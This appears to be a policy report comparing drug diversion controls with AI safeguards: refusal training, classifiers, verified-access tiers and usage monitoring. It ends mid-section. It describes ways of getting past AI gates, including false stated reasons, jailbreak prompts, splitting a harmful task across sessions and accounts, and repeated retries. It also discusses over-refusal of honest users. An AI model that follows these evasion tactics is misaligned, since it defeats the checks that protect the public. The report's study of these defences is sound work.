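# What drug diversion research implies for refusals and access controls in AI systems

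## How controlled drugs and AI capabilities are gated

Drug diversion is the movement of a controlled drug from lawful supply to someone not authorised to have it. Controlled drugs include opioid painkillers, stimulants and sedatives that patients need but that can cause dependence and death, so governments allow many of them to be supplied only through gatekeepers. A gatekeeper is a person, a firm or, more recently, an AI system that must approve a request before anything is supplied. Researchers have spent decades measuring how drugs get past gatekeepers and how much the countermeasures help.

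AI companies have since built gates of their own. Current models can find flaws in software and help plan experiments with viruses. These capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can serve protective or harmful ends. For example, a security team can repair a software flaw that an intruder would use to break in. For that reason, the models that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, offers to the general public block most cybersecurity work, while vetted professionals meet fewer blocks, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the federal agency that polices controlled drugs in the United States, faces the same tension. According to its *Pharmacist's Manual* (2022), the DEA must prevent diversion while maintaining an adequate supply for medicine and research.

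### From the factory to the patient

The Controlled Substances Act, the main US federal drug statute, sorts drugs into five schedules according to their accepted medical use, their potential for abuse and the dependence they are likely to cause. Heroin and LSD are in Schedule I, which is for drugs without an accepted medical use, and doctors may not prescribe them. Schedule II holds medicines with a high potential for abuse, including morphine, oxycodone, fentanyl and the stimulants amphetamine and methylphenidate. The remaining schedules cover drugs with progressively lower risk. Ketamine and most anabolic steroids are in Schedule III, diazepam and tramadol are in Schedule IV, and Schedule V typically holds medicines such as cough syrups with a little codeine.

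With some exemptions, federal regulations (eCFR) require anyone who manufactures, distributes, dispenses, imports or exports a controlled substance to register with the DEA. DEA calls this a "closed system" in which drugs pass from one registrant to the next and each registrant must account for every transaction. A pharmacy also needs a state licence and must renew its DEA registration every three years. A chain must register each of its shops separately, and DEA can revoke a registration.

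Distributors deliver the manufacturer's tablets to pharmacies and hospitals, and controls at this end of the supply chain track quantities. Pharmacies order Schedule II drugs on a dedicated DEA form or its electronic equivalent, take regular inventories, and report thefts and significant losses. Manufacturers and distributors don't meet the patient, so they can't judge whether a particular person should have the drug.

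That judgement begins with the prescriber, who may be a physician, dentist, podiatrist, veterinarian or other practitioner with state authority to prescribe. Most prescribers hold their own DEA registration, though hospital staff can work under the hospital's. A prescription is valid only if the practitioner issues it for a legitimate medical purpose and in the usual course of professional practice. An assistant may prepare a prescription for the practitioner to sign, and may phone it in to the pharmacy if the drug is in Schedules III to V, but the practitioner may not delegate the decision that a medical need exists.

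The pharmacist then has to judge the prescription again. Under section 1306.04 of title 21 (eCFR, *Purpose of issue of prescription*), which dates from 1971, the prescriber is responsible for proper prescribing, but "a corresponding responsibility rests with the pharmacist who fills the prescription". An order that a doctor writes outside the usual course of treatment or legitimate research is not a prescription, even if the doctor is real and registered and signed it. A pharmacist who knowingly fills such an order therefore supplies a controlled drug without a prescription and faces criminal penalties, as does the person who issued it.

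The rule applies to pharmacists who "knowingly" fill an invalid prescription, so by its wording an honest pharmacist deceived by a good forgery is not a criminal. DEA reads "knowingly" to include deliberately ignoring a high probability that the prescription has no medical purpose, and cites a 1994 appeals court decision, *United States v. Veal*, in support. The offense is a felony that can bring prison and end a pharmacist's career, and the pharmacy can lose its registration. According to DEA's manual, the law does not oblige pharmacists to dispense doubtful prescriptions, and refusing them carries no penalty under federal drug law. The manual is guidance without the force of law, but the incentives it describes clearly favor refusing a doubtful prescription.

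*Be Aware of Corresponding Responsibility* (2019), an article in the trade magazine *Pharmacy Times*, describes this arrangement as "at least 2 gatekeepers". The second gatekeeper, the pharmacist, is useful because pharmacists hold their own licences and carry their own liability, which gives them reasons to refuse that do not depend on the doctor's opinion.

The patient comes last and needs no registration, because the prescription authorises them to receive the drug. Prescribers and pharmacists can also consult a prescription drug monitoring programme (PDMP), a state database of the controlled drugs that pharmacies have dispensed. New York ran an early version from 1918 to 1921, and by 2021 every state and the District of Columbia had one. Many states also passed a must-access rule, which requires prescribers to check the database before they prescribe. Joshi, Jent and colleagues (2025),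 in *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program*, count two states with such a rule in 2013 and thirty-six in 2020.

### One request through an AI company's safeguards

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses a worked example in which a user asks a model to write working attack code for a published flaw in a popular web framework. The intended user is a defender who wants to confirm that a repair worked, but the prompt doesn't include that reason, and an attacker could type the same words.

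The first control on a request is the model's own training. Developers train models to recognise certain requests and refuse them, and a refusal can still include safer help. In one default response that OpenAI published, the model declined to write attack code and offered a scanner for vulnerable versions and rules for detecting an attack. Refusal training has improved quickly, but some harmful requests still get through. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round refusal training, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Those prompts were designed as attacks, so the figures do not describe ordinary traffic.

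Classifiers are programs, separate from the main model, that label requests or answers as risky and can block them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two stages. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower "safety reasoner", a model trained to sort answers by type of threat, blocks those in the high-risk classes. For some higher-risk uses, another classifier tracks patterns in the main model's internal activity while it writes. When a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until a second check blocks or clears the answer. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same prompt. This separation partly resembles a pharmacist's independent check on a doctor's prescription,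 although here one company controls both safeguards.

Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories to decide what the classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5 should block. Prohibited use includes ransomware and other malware. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and writing attack code. Low-risk dual use includes tasks such as scanning public systems, and benign use includes debugging and routine patching. Anthropic set the classifiers to block the first two categories and a large part of the third, as a "safety margin". The request in OpenAI's example would count as high-risk dual use. Anthropic said it blocks that category because whether the work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with whose authorisation. A prompt seldom contains trustworthy evidence of either, and Anthropic expected to keep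 blocking such work until it could better limit access to people it could vouch for.

The next layer of control applies to accounts. In a trusted access programme, verified users meet fewer refusals or can use more capable models. The company checks who the users are and what work they do, continues to monitor them, and still blocks the most harmful requests.

In OpenAI's example, a verified user received the attack code with documentation. Tests on Astra show how much verification can affect what the model will do. With OpenAI's full default safeguards, the model completed 2.4% of tasks that called for proof-of-concept attack code. With the access that verified defenders receive, it completed 92%. On simulated attacks like those security teams stage against their own employers, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%, OpenAI reports. The model was the same in both conditions, and almost the whole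 difference came from what OpenAI was prepared to assume about the user, so the quality of the identity check matters a great deal.

Programmes differ in how many levels of permission they offer. OpenAI's has two, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026), and Anthropic's has three. Some uses are prohibited at every level, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. OpenAI also applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts that it rates as higher risk. The same prompt can therefore face strict, ordinary or lenient controls depending on who sends it.

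User verification is less developed in biology. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of biological requests that models should refuse or allow, notes that neighbouring fields already verify users by their institution but that nobody has done so systematically for AI biosecurity. OpenAI runs a separate programme for eligible life-sciences organisations. For everyone else, the model and the classifiers are the main safeguards. SecureBio, an outside tester, used the benchmark to evaluate Astra's safeguards. They stopped more of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused than the previous model's did (82.9%, up from 66.2%), but let through fewer of the benign ones (95.3%, down from 99%).

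The last layer works after the model has answered. Accounts that cross a risk threshold go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI may also act against dual-use activity if the pattern escalates towards harm, even if each request looked acceptable on its own. Reviewers need records for this, so Anthropic requires most members of its programme to let it retain their data.

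These layers let a company do more than allow or refuse a request. *Navigating Dual-Use* (2024), from Irregular, a firm that tests AI systems for security risks, sets out five responses: allow, allow and monitor, allow after verification, refuse and monitor, and refuse. It also recommends verification for dual-use techniques above a certain level of difficulty, on the grounds that beginners' material is easy to find anyway and most people who need expert material work for organisations a provider can check. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) applies a similar gradient to whole capabilities. Developers would promote low-risk ones widely, manage access to medium-risk ones, and deny the most dangerous by default to all but a few selected defenders. Both proposals resemble drug scheduling, except that a company sets the boundaries and can change them when it likes.

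### The counterparts, and the ways round them

| Drug control | AI counterpart | What the part does |
|---|---|---|
| Schedules I to V | Categories of use, from benign to prohibited | Sets how strict the gate is |
| Prescriber and pharmacist | Model and classifier | Judge the single request; either can stop it |
| DEA registration | User verification | Settles who may handle the riskier material |
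| PDMP | Usage monitoring | Keeps a history in which patterns show up |
| Street supply | Open-weight models | Serves people outside the gates |

The DEA registers the people who supply drugs, whereas a trusted access programme verifies the people who receive a capability. A verified penetration tester is closer to a registered doctor than to a patient, because tester and doctor both hold a standing permission and decide case by case how to use it.

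The bottom row covers supply that no gatekeeper controls. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, after which its maker can no longer refuse requests, verify users or monitor use. *Asymmetry by Design* concedes that access restrictions cannot fully keep similar abilities from adversaries, who can use open models just behind the frontier, steal a restricted model or develop their own. In biology, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists "open-weight leakage" and inconsistent customer verification as the current gaps at cloud and computing providers.

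The comparison can suggest hypotheses about where an AI gate is likely to fail and what its operator should count, but a result about pharmacies proves nothing about classifiers. Some of the pairs in the table will turn out to be less similar than they look, and the report tests their limits after presenting the drug evidence.

Much of that evidence concerns ways around controls, and most of these already have an AI version. A patient can tell one doctor a convincing false story, and a user can falsely claim to be testing their own system, as Irregular describes. Doctor shopping means obtaining the same kind of drug from several prescribers who do not know of one another. The threat model in OpenAI's system card includes a similar tactic, in which a user spreads individually permissible steps over several sessions, accounts and products. Forged prescriptions and stolen prescriber credentials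 correspond to compromised trusted accounts, and *BioTIER* adds spoofing and credential sharing.

Other routes don't require deceiving the gatekeeper. Patients with a valid prescription pass tablets on to friends and relatives, much as a verified user might use an approved tool outside its approved scope. Some prescribers and pharmacists approve far too much, through carelessness or for money. People who are refused may switch to another source, which researchers call displacement. The new source may be safer or, as with illicit fentanyl, much more dangerous. Each attempt to close a route also produces false positives, in which the gatekeeper turns away legitimate patients or users.

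## What a gatekeeper can tell from a single request

No blood test can measure pain, so a doctor deciding whether to prescribe an opioid relies heavily on what the patient says. An AI model asked for attack code is in a similar position, because it often has only the conversation to go on. The easiest way to get past either gatekeeper is to tell a false story. Medical researchers have sent actors to doctors to measure how often the doctors notice such stories.

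### Actors in the consulting room

An unannounced standardised patient is an actor who presents the same rehearsed symptoms and history to every doctor. In *Is physician implicit bias associated with differences in care by patient race*, Fiscella, Epstein and colleagues (2021) used such actors in a test that closely resembles a dishonest request for opioids. Between 2012 and 2016, the actors visited cancer specialists and primary care doctors in New York, Indiana and Michigan. They said they had advanced lung cancer, had just moved from another state to be near an adult child, and still had bone pain despite taking more than the prescribed dose of their medicine. The researchers had already sent each practice invented scans, pathology reports and doctors' notes.

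The doctors had agreed to two secretly recorded visits from actors, but didn't know when the actors would come or what they would claim. Even with prompting, the doctors identified the actor in only 15% of 183 visits. About three-quarters of the visits ended with an opioid prescription for someone who didn't have cancer.

In a study of racial bias, Fiscella and colleagues found that prescribing also varied for reasons unrelated to the patient's story. Doctors who scored higher on a test of implicit bias prescribed opioids more often to white actors and slightly less often to Black actors with the same script. Doctors with lower scores showed the opposite pattern. The bias test was an unvalidated adaptation, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

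Other studies report even lower detection rates. A 2009 systematic review, *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, found three reports that gave a detection rate, which was about 3%. In *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, actors consulted doctors in China online about hives or a child's diarrhoea. No doctor voiced suspicion, which the researchers counted as a detection rate of zero. The online setting is the closest of these to a chatbot's, but the zero is weak evidence because a doctor who doubts a patient may well not say so. Many studies don't report on detection at all, including 48 of the 128 articles in *A systematic review of the use of unannounced standardized patients* (2025).

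A real drug-seeker might be easier to catch than these actors, who had training, consistent scripts and sometimes a forged medical history. But the doctors in Fiscella's study knew that actors were coming, and an ordinary doctor gets no such warning. A larger problem is that detection rates leave out false positives, the honest patients whom doctors wrongly suspect. A doctor who suspected every patient would catch every actor but would be useless as a gatekeeper.

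### What doctors and pharmacists go by

*Clinician impression versus prescription drug monitoring program criteria* (2013) measured both kinds of error. At two academic hospitals, 38 emergency clinicians recorded whether they suspected drug-seeking in 544 visits for back pain, dental pain or headache. The researchers compared these impressions with records from the prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP). They counted a patient as drug-seeking if the patient had received at least four opioid prescriptions from at least four providers in the previous twelve months.

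The clinicians suspected 63.2% of the patients who met that definition and 27.3% of those who didn't. Only 41.2% of the patients they suspected met it. The record is an imperfect standard, because a patient in real pain can see four doctors, and someone lying to get opioids may need to see only one. Still, it gave the clinicians information they had not got from the conversation. After reading it, they changed their plans in 9.5% of cases. 35 patients received opioids that the clinician had not planned to give, and 16 did not receive a prescription that the clinician had planned.

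Some details of the visit helped predict a suspicious record. Asking for an opioid by name roughly doubled the odds (odds ratio 1.91), and a suspicious history or symptoms out of proportion to the examination had effects of about the same size. Which of the two hospitals the patient visited was a stronger predictor than any of these (odds ratio 3.1).

Doctors seem to react to a named drug much more strongly than that. Fischer, McKinlay and colleagues (2017), in *Physician assessments of drug seeking behavior*, showed 192 primary care doctors a film of an actor with symptoms of sciatica. In half the films, the patient said that a spouse's leftover oxycodone had worked well. In the other half, the patient asked only for help with the pain. Among doctors who heard the drug named, 21% listed drug-seeking as a possible diagnosis, compared with 3% of those who didn't, an eightfold difference in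 odds after adjustment. The estimate is imprecise and the setting differs from the emergency departments, but the gap suggests that doctors give a weak clue too much weight.

Suspecting drug-seeking had little effect on what the doctors would have prescribed. Of those who listed it as a possibility, 61% would have prescribed some opioid, against 60% of the rest. Of the doctors who heard the patient ask for oxycodone, 20% would have prescribed it, compared with 1% of the others. In interviews, 52 of 95 doctors who had seen the oxycodone request brought up drug-seeking, but only two concluded that it was the most likely explanation. Among the other 50, the most common reason for doubting it was that the patient seemed truthful and his story fitted. One doctor said, "Perhaps I'm gullible, but I believed his story," and cited the patient's demeanour, his account of the symptoms and his statement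 that he was a vice president, which nobody had checked.

Some of the doctors would give a few days' tablets, wait for test results and decide about the rest later, which limits the harm if they believed the wrong person.

Pharmacists appear to give a patient's circumstances much less weight when they have a record to consult. In *What influences Australian pharmacists' decisions to supply opioids?*, Picco, Xia and colleagues (2025) asked 598 pharmacists to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to fill opioid prescriptions for fictional patients. They randomly varied the patient's details and the monitoring system's alert. An alert about multiple prescribers lowered the rating by 3.8 points. An alert about a high dose lowered it by 2.8, while a higher dose on the prescription itself lowered it by only about a quarter of a point. No detail about the patient or the prescription changed the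 rating by as much as half a point. Being a regular customer raised it by 0.25, and being unemployed lowered it by 0.42.

The pharmacists were saying what they would do for invented patients, so their answers can't show whether they would have been right. The answers do show that pharmacists trust the dispensing history on their screen, which a patient can't change, more than a back injury the patient could have made up at the counter.

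Written evidence helps only if somebody reads it critically. Kamba, Mulangwa and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance of private pharmacies in Uganda with controlled prescription drugs regulations*, sent test buyers to 27 pharmacies that stocked pethidine, a strong opioid injection. Ten supplied it on an invalid prescription that lacked details such as the dose and the prescriber's full name and address. Four of nine wholesalers filled bulk orders from pharmacies and clinics that didn't exist. But five of the 27 pharmacies sold pethidine to a buyer with no prescription, so the invalid prescription probably didn't deceive all ten. The researchers had looked for pharmacies likely to stock the drug, so the rates may not hold for Uganda as a whole.

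### When few requests are dishonest

Even a good check produces mostly false alarms if nearly everyone is honest. Suppose that 70 of 10,000 patients are dishonest, a share of 0.7% taken from research on doctor shopping. Suppose also, for illustration, that a check catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 56 dishonest patients and about 497 of the 9,930 honest ones, so only about one in ten flagged patients is dishonest. It also misses 14 dishonest patients.

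When a check flags someone, the odds that the person is dishonest rise by a factor equal to the share of dishonest people it flags divided by the share of honest people it flags. This check flags 80% of dishonest people and 5% of honest people, so the factor is 16, and starting odds of about 1 to 142 become about 1 to 9. The factor for the emergency clinicians' impressions was only 2.3. Their suspicions matched the record 41.2% of the time because about 23% of the patients in that study met the definition, a share implied by the study's published rates. If the share had been 0.7%, fewer than 2% of their suspicions would have been right.

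An AI service may face a much lower base rate. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, 10 million requests contain 100 harmful ones. The same check catches 80 of these and wrongly flags about 500,000 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in 6,250 is correct. For one flag in ten to be correct, the check could wrongly flag only about 7 in every 100,000 harmless requests.

| Illustrative case | Requests checked | Harmful or dishonest | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are right |
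|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, imagined check | 10,000 | 70 | 56 | 497 | 10% |
| Clinic, emergency clinicians' accuracy | 10,000 | 70 | 44 | 2,711 | 1.6% |
| AI service, imagined check | 10 million | 100 | 80 | 499,995 | 0.016% |
| AI service, 0.5% wrongly flagged | 10 million | 100 | 80 | about 50,000 | 0.16% |
| AI service, after a topic filter | 100,000 | 100 | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

The fourth row uses a false-positive rate that researchers reported in 2025 for Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system for screening prompts and answers, but the 80% catch rate is still an assumption. The last row shows a hypothetical case in which a first filter discards 99% of the traffic as unrelated to anything dangerous and loses none of the harmful requests. Harmful requests then make up one in 1,000 of what remains, and the second check raises about a hundredth as many false alarms per harmful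 request caught as it would on all traffic. This is a good reason to screen in stages, as OpenAI's classifiers do.

Even so, more than 98% of the flags in that last row are wrong. An operator who treats every flag as proof of bad intent will mostly punish honest people (see "What refusals cost legitimate users"). A flag is better used as a reason to take a milder step, such as asking a question, giving a more limited answer or requesting proof of identity. If the possible harm is catastrophic, a refusal can still be justified when only one flag in thousands is right.

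### The same words from different senders

Some evidence in a request does not depend on the sender's honesty. Irregular's example is code that applies non-standard encryption across large parts of a file system, which looks much more like ransomware than like a privacy tool. A provider might also consider timing, refusing to write attack code for a software flaw published yesterday but allowing it for an old one that most systems have already patched.

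For many requests, though, the text doesn't show whether answering would be harmful. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might someone who wants to alter a virus so that it escapes immunity. The wording is the same in both cases, so reading it more skilfully would not tell the two people apart. Wybitul calls this the grey zone, where harmfulness depends on who is asking and why.

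A system that sees only the text of a request cannot avoid refusing some legitimate users and answering some dangerous ones. Dangerous users can also get answers by splitting a harmful task into permissible steps, which Wybitul calls a decomposition attack.

Wybitul finds the same gap in each existing method. Unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, removes it for every user. Safety-trained models and classifiers can take context into account, but nearly all of that context comes from the user, who can invent it. Making a model harder to jailbreak doesn't help, because a user who asks a grey-zone question in plain words isn't jailbreaking the model.

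The proposed remedy is to match categories of content to credentials that someone else has checked. In Wybitul's example from biology, basic knowledge stays open to all, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and detailed questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. When the model produces an answer, the system classifies it and checks whether the user holds the matching credential. If not, the system can refuse and name the credential needed. If the classification is uncertain, it can log the exchange and review the answer before releasing it.

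Wybitul estimates that an identity check would cost less than two dollars per user. It would mainly deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators, since a gatekeeper can infer little about a person's intentions from a passport. The certificates for high-risk categories are more informative because their holders have already shown another body that they can handle dangerous material responsibly.

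The case for the scheme is strongest where a provider would otherwise refuse. Users who verify gain access, those who decline are no worse off, and safety need not suffer if the requirement is strict enough to deter most adversaries. Demanding credentials for answers that are now freely available is harder to justify, because it inconveniences honest people. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, and considers that burden acceptable in that field. The estimate doesn't measure how many researchers would give up or fail to qualify. Wybitul acknowledges that some countries don't offer the relevant certificates, and that linking real names to questions creates a risk of surveillance.

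Wybitul's proposal was conceptual and untested. AI companies have since built similar trusted access programmes for cybersecurity. Wybitul's question covers both who is asking and why, but a credential establishes only who. A certified virologist can have bad intentions, just as a registered doctor can write a corrupt prescription. Still, the share of dangerous people is probably much lower among credentialed users than among users in general.

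### A reply as a policy

Most users of a general chatbot will never show a certificate, but the model still has to answer them. *Claude's constitution*, in which Anthropic describes the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models, handles this by treating each reply as a policy. Many people send nearly the same message and the model can't tell them apart, so a decision about one is in effect a decision about all of them. The model should therefore imagine everyone who might plausibly send that message and choose the reply that works best across the group.

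The idea can be written as a comparison. Let p be the share of senders of a given type, b the benefit that a reply brings to a sender of that type, and h the harm that the sender does with it. The value of a reply is the sum, over all types, of p × (b − h), and the best reply is the one with the highest value. With only two types the rule becomes simpler. If a share q of senders would do harm H, and the rest would each gain B, then answering beats refusing when

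(1 − q) × B > q × H.

When one sender in 100,000 is bad, refusal is right only if the harm from answering that sender is at least 99,999 times the benefit of answering a good one. A debugging question never comes near that threshold. Help with a pandemic pathogen could easily pass it, even if almost everyone who asked were honest. The harm should include only what the answer adds, so it is small when a quick search would find the same information.

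Consider a user who says they are a nurse and asks how much of a common painkiller is a dangerous overdose. People sending this message would include nurses, students, and carers who think a professional title will get them a straighter answer. A few would be thinking of harming themselves or someone else. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people send it and 1% are in that last group. Suppose also that a full answer benefits each of the others by one unit, and that a refusal counts as zero.

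A full answer is then worth 9,900 − 100H. A guarded answer would say at what point someone needs emergency treatment, warn that serious damage can begin before symptoms appear, and give contacts for poison advice and crisis support. If it keeps 90% of the benefit and prevents three-quarters of the harm, it is worth 8,910 − 25H. The full answer is best while H is below about 13 units, the guarded answer is best between there and about 356, and above that the model should refuse. The figures are invented, but the guarded answer is best over a wide range because it serves the honest senders almost as well and is much less useful to the others. Doctors make a similar compromise when they prescribe a few days' tablets.

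Who sends a question also depends on where it is asked. A tool that a hospital provides only to its clinical staff will get the same question from a safer group than a public chatbot will, so it could reasonably answer in full. Anthropic wrote its constitution for general-access models and says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

The main argument against giving any weight to the word "nurse" is that anyone can type it. If the claim gets a fuller answer, refused users will learn to add it, and the share of dangerous senders among self-described nurses will rise. If that share rises from 1% to 10% in the same example, the full answer is best only while H is below 1.2, and refusal becomes best above about 32 instead of 356. Deceiving a doctor takes an appointment and a performance, whereas a chatbot user can rewrite one sentence and try again within seconds.

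Defenders of the policy view can reply that their view doesn't require the model to believe the nurse. The plausible senders already include liars, and a careful designer would estimate what share will be lying once the trick is widely known. If the answer is still worth giving at that higher share, the model can safely use the stated reason to shape it, for instance by including the clinical detail a nurse would need. Overdose thresholds may well pass this test, because medical references already publish them and a liar gains little. Working attack code for an unpatched flaw probably fails it, and in that case the model should ignore the stated reason and the provider should ask for a credential.

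This reply is persuasive for low and moderate harms, but it depends on an estimate of q that a model can't make from one conversation. The emergency clinicians could check their impressions against a dispensing record and see how often they were wrong. An AI provider rarely learns what a user did with an answer, so a bad guess about who is asking can go uncorrected, and the model will apply it to everyone who sends the same message.

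## Asking many gatekeepers until one agrees

A patient who is refused a prescription, or who gets one and wants more, can go to another doctor. This is called doctor shopping, and it works as long as the doctors don't know the patient is seeing the others. Better judgement by each doctor does little to stop it, because each visit can look reasonable on its own. Researchers find it afterwards in pharmacy records that link all of a patient's prescriptions.

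### How many patients do it

McDonald and Carlson (2013), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Opioid Diversion by “Doctor Shoppers”*, produced the first published estimate for the whole United States. They obtained records of 146.1 million opioid prescriptions dispensed in 2008 by about 37,000 retail pharmacies, 76% of the country's total. A data company had linked the prescriptions to 48.4 million people using the patients' encrypted names, birth dates and addresses.

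The researchers identified everyone who bought an opioid in the first 60 days of the year, which after weighting represented 19 million patients. They then counted how many different prescribers each patient used in the remaining ten months. Of these patients, 43% used none because they bought no more opioids. About 3% used five to nine prescribers, 0.35% used ten to nineteen, and 0.04% used twenty or more, including a few who used over 200.

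Doctor shoppers are presumably somewhere in that tail, along with some very ill people. McDonald and Carlson didn't pick a cut-off. They used a finite mixture model, which treats the patients as a blend of several groups and works out from the counts how large each group is and how it behaves. Within a group, patients pick up new prescribers at random around an average rate λ, so the chance that a patient has exactly N of them follows the Poisson distribution:

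P(N; λ) = λ^N × e^(−λ) / N!

With a single group, the model predicted that about 19,000 patients would have more than five prescribers. The real number was 359,000. The researchers therefore let the population contain several groups, each with its own rate and its own share π of the patients:

P(N) = π₁ × P(N; λ₁) + π₂ × P(N; λ₂) + π₃ × P(N; λ₃)

Three groups fitted the data closely, and adding a fourth didn't improve the fit. Patients in the largest group averaged less than one further prescriber, and those in the middle group averaged between about one and four. The outlying group averaged ten. Adults in that group averaged about fifteen if they had ever paid cash and about eight if insurance had covered everything. Paying cash can keep a purchase off an insurer's records.

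The model gives each patient a probability of belonging to the outlying group. For example, the data represented 437 women born in 1972 who never paid cash and used exactly seven prescribers in ten months. Each had a probability of 0.47, so the researchers added 205 women to their total but could not say which ones.

These probabilities add up to 135,000 people, or 0.7% of the patients, the share used in the previous section's base-rate example. On average, each obtained 32 opioid prescriptions from 10 prescribers. Together they bought 1.9% of all opioid prescriptions and 4% of the total amount by weight, enough to give each of them the equivalent of 109 milligrams of morphine a day for a year. They favored oxycodone most, buying 5.3% of it by weight.

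McDonald and Carlson call their estimates approximate upper bounds, because the Poisson distribution probably understates how much honest patients vary in the number of prescribers they use. The number varies partly because a family doctor may prescribe a few days' tablets and refer the patient to a specialist, who prescribes more. Patients also differ in ways that age, sex and payment method don't capture. A model that allowed for this extra variation would attribute more of the high counts to honest patients and fewer to the outlying group.

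Other errors lower the estimate. The linking missed patients who used aliases, and the records left out drugs that hospitals and pain clinics dispensed directly. The researchers had no diagnoses, so they assumed that people in the outlying group were doctor shopping. The large doses support that assumption, and so does the group's age profile, which peaks at 26 to 35, as it does for self-reported misuse. But the total includes about 4,000 children under 15, and some of the adults may have had badly coordinated care.

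### Where to draw the line

Most researchers use a fixed threshold instead, such as a minimum number of prescribers and pharmacies within a year. Delcher, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Defining “Doctor Shopping” with Dispensing Data*, reviewed 95 American studies and found 72 different combinations of prescribers, pharmacies and time period, with periods ranging from one week to four years. The most common rule was at least four prescribers and four pharmacies, usually within a year.

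The choice makes an enormous difference to the count:

| Definition | Records | Share of opioid patients |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping prescriptions from 2 or more prescribers within 30 days | US pharmacies, 18 months from 2008 | 13.1% |
| Overlapping prescriptions from 2 or more prescribers, filled at 3 or more pharmacies | US pharmacies, 18 months from 2008 | 0.3% |
| 3 or more prescribers and 3 or more pharmacies in a year | Massachusetts, 2006 | 1.6% (about 9,000 people) |
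| 4 or more of each | Massachusetts, 2006 | about 0.5% (2,748 people) |
| 5 or more of each | Massachusetts, 2006 | 0.2% (1,149 people) |
| Outlying group in the mixture model | US pharmacies, 2008 | 0.7% |

The Massachusetts figures cover only Schedule II opioids, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. The three Massachusetts rows use the same records, though, and raising the threshold from three to five removes seven-eighths of the suspects and cuts their share of Schedule II opioid prescriptions from 7.7% to 1.5%. (Delcher and colleagues place the last two counts in California, but the study they cite used Massachusetts records.) In the 18-month data, requiring a third pharmacy cuts the share of patients who count as suspects from about one in eight to one in 330.

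A low threshold for the number of doctors a patient sees flags many people with ordinary reasons for seeing several. *Early Detection of Prescription Drug Abuse Using Doctor Shopping Monitoring*, a French review, gives cancer, palliative care and referral to a specialist as examples. One Californian study that McDonald and Carlson discuss found no evidence that patients with two to five prescribers were more likely to misuse opioids than patients with one. A high threshold misses doctor shoppers who stay below it, such as those who stop at four doctors.

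Many of the flags can be wrong. Florida's monitoring programme flagged 684 patients, but after staff reviewed the records, only 63 cases led to a report to a doctor or the police. Doctor shopping has become rarer, and Delcher and colleagues also found no sign that anyone adjusts the thresholds for flagging patients in response, so the share of false flags has probably grown.

### The arithmetic of asking again

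Suppose that every gatekeeper refuses a dishonest request with probability q, and that each decides independently. The chance that two refuse is q × q, and the chance that all n refuse is q^n. The chance that at least one agrees is everything else:

1 − q^n

If each doctor refuses nine times in ten, a patient who asks ten doctors has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of getting a prescription. To keep that chance below 5%, each doctor would have to refuse about 99.5% of the time.

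| Each gatekeeper refuses | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The table's diagonals show that making ten times as many attempts roughly cancels a tenfold improvement in the gatekeepers. It is hard to improve a doctor or a model that much, but ten more attempts may take only an afternoon.

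Real gatekeepers differ in how often they refuse, so the chance that all of them refuse is the product of their separate refusal rates rather than q^n. If nine gatekeepers refuse 99.9% of the time and one refuses half the time, someone who tries all ten succeeds about 50% of the time, almost entirely because of the lenient one. Making the other nine refuse every time would barely change that.

Nobody knows q for doctor shoppers, because pharmacy records contain only the visits that ended in a prescription. If doctors agreed 10% of the time, collecting prescriptions from ten of them would take about 100 visits on average. If they agreed 75% of the time, as doctors did with the actors who claimed to have lung cancer, it would take about 13.

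Doctor shoppers seem to rely more on one regular doctor than on new ones. *The majority of opioid prescriptions in Israel between 2010 and 2020* cites a Californian study in which doctor shoppers got 40% of their opioids, measured by strength, from their main prescriber and only 9% from prescribers they used once. Asking many doctors may matter mostly as a way to find one who keeps agreeing (see "Gatekeepers who approve too much").

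Asking more than one doctor also helps honest patients. If each doctor wrongly refuses one honest patient in five, two doctors deciding independently will both refuse only one in 25. A rule against asking twice would therefore stop some doctor shoppers but also leave more patients in pain.

### Ten doctors and ten copies of one model

An AI model's decisions across ten conversations are correlated because they all come from the same trained parameters, whereas ten doctors differ in training and tolerance for risk. The formula therefore has to be applied to AI models with some care.

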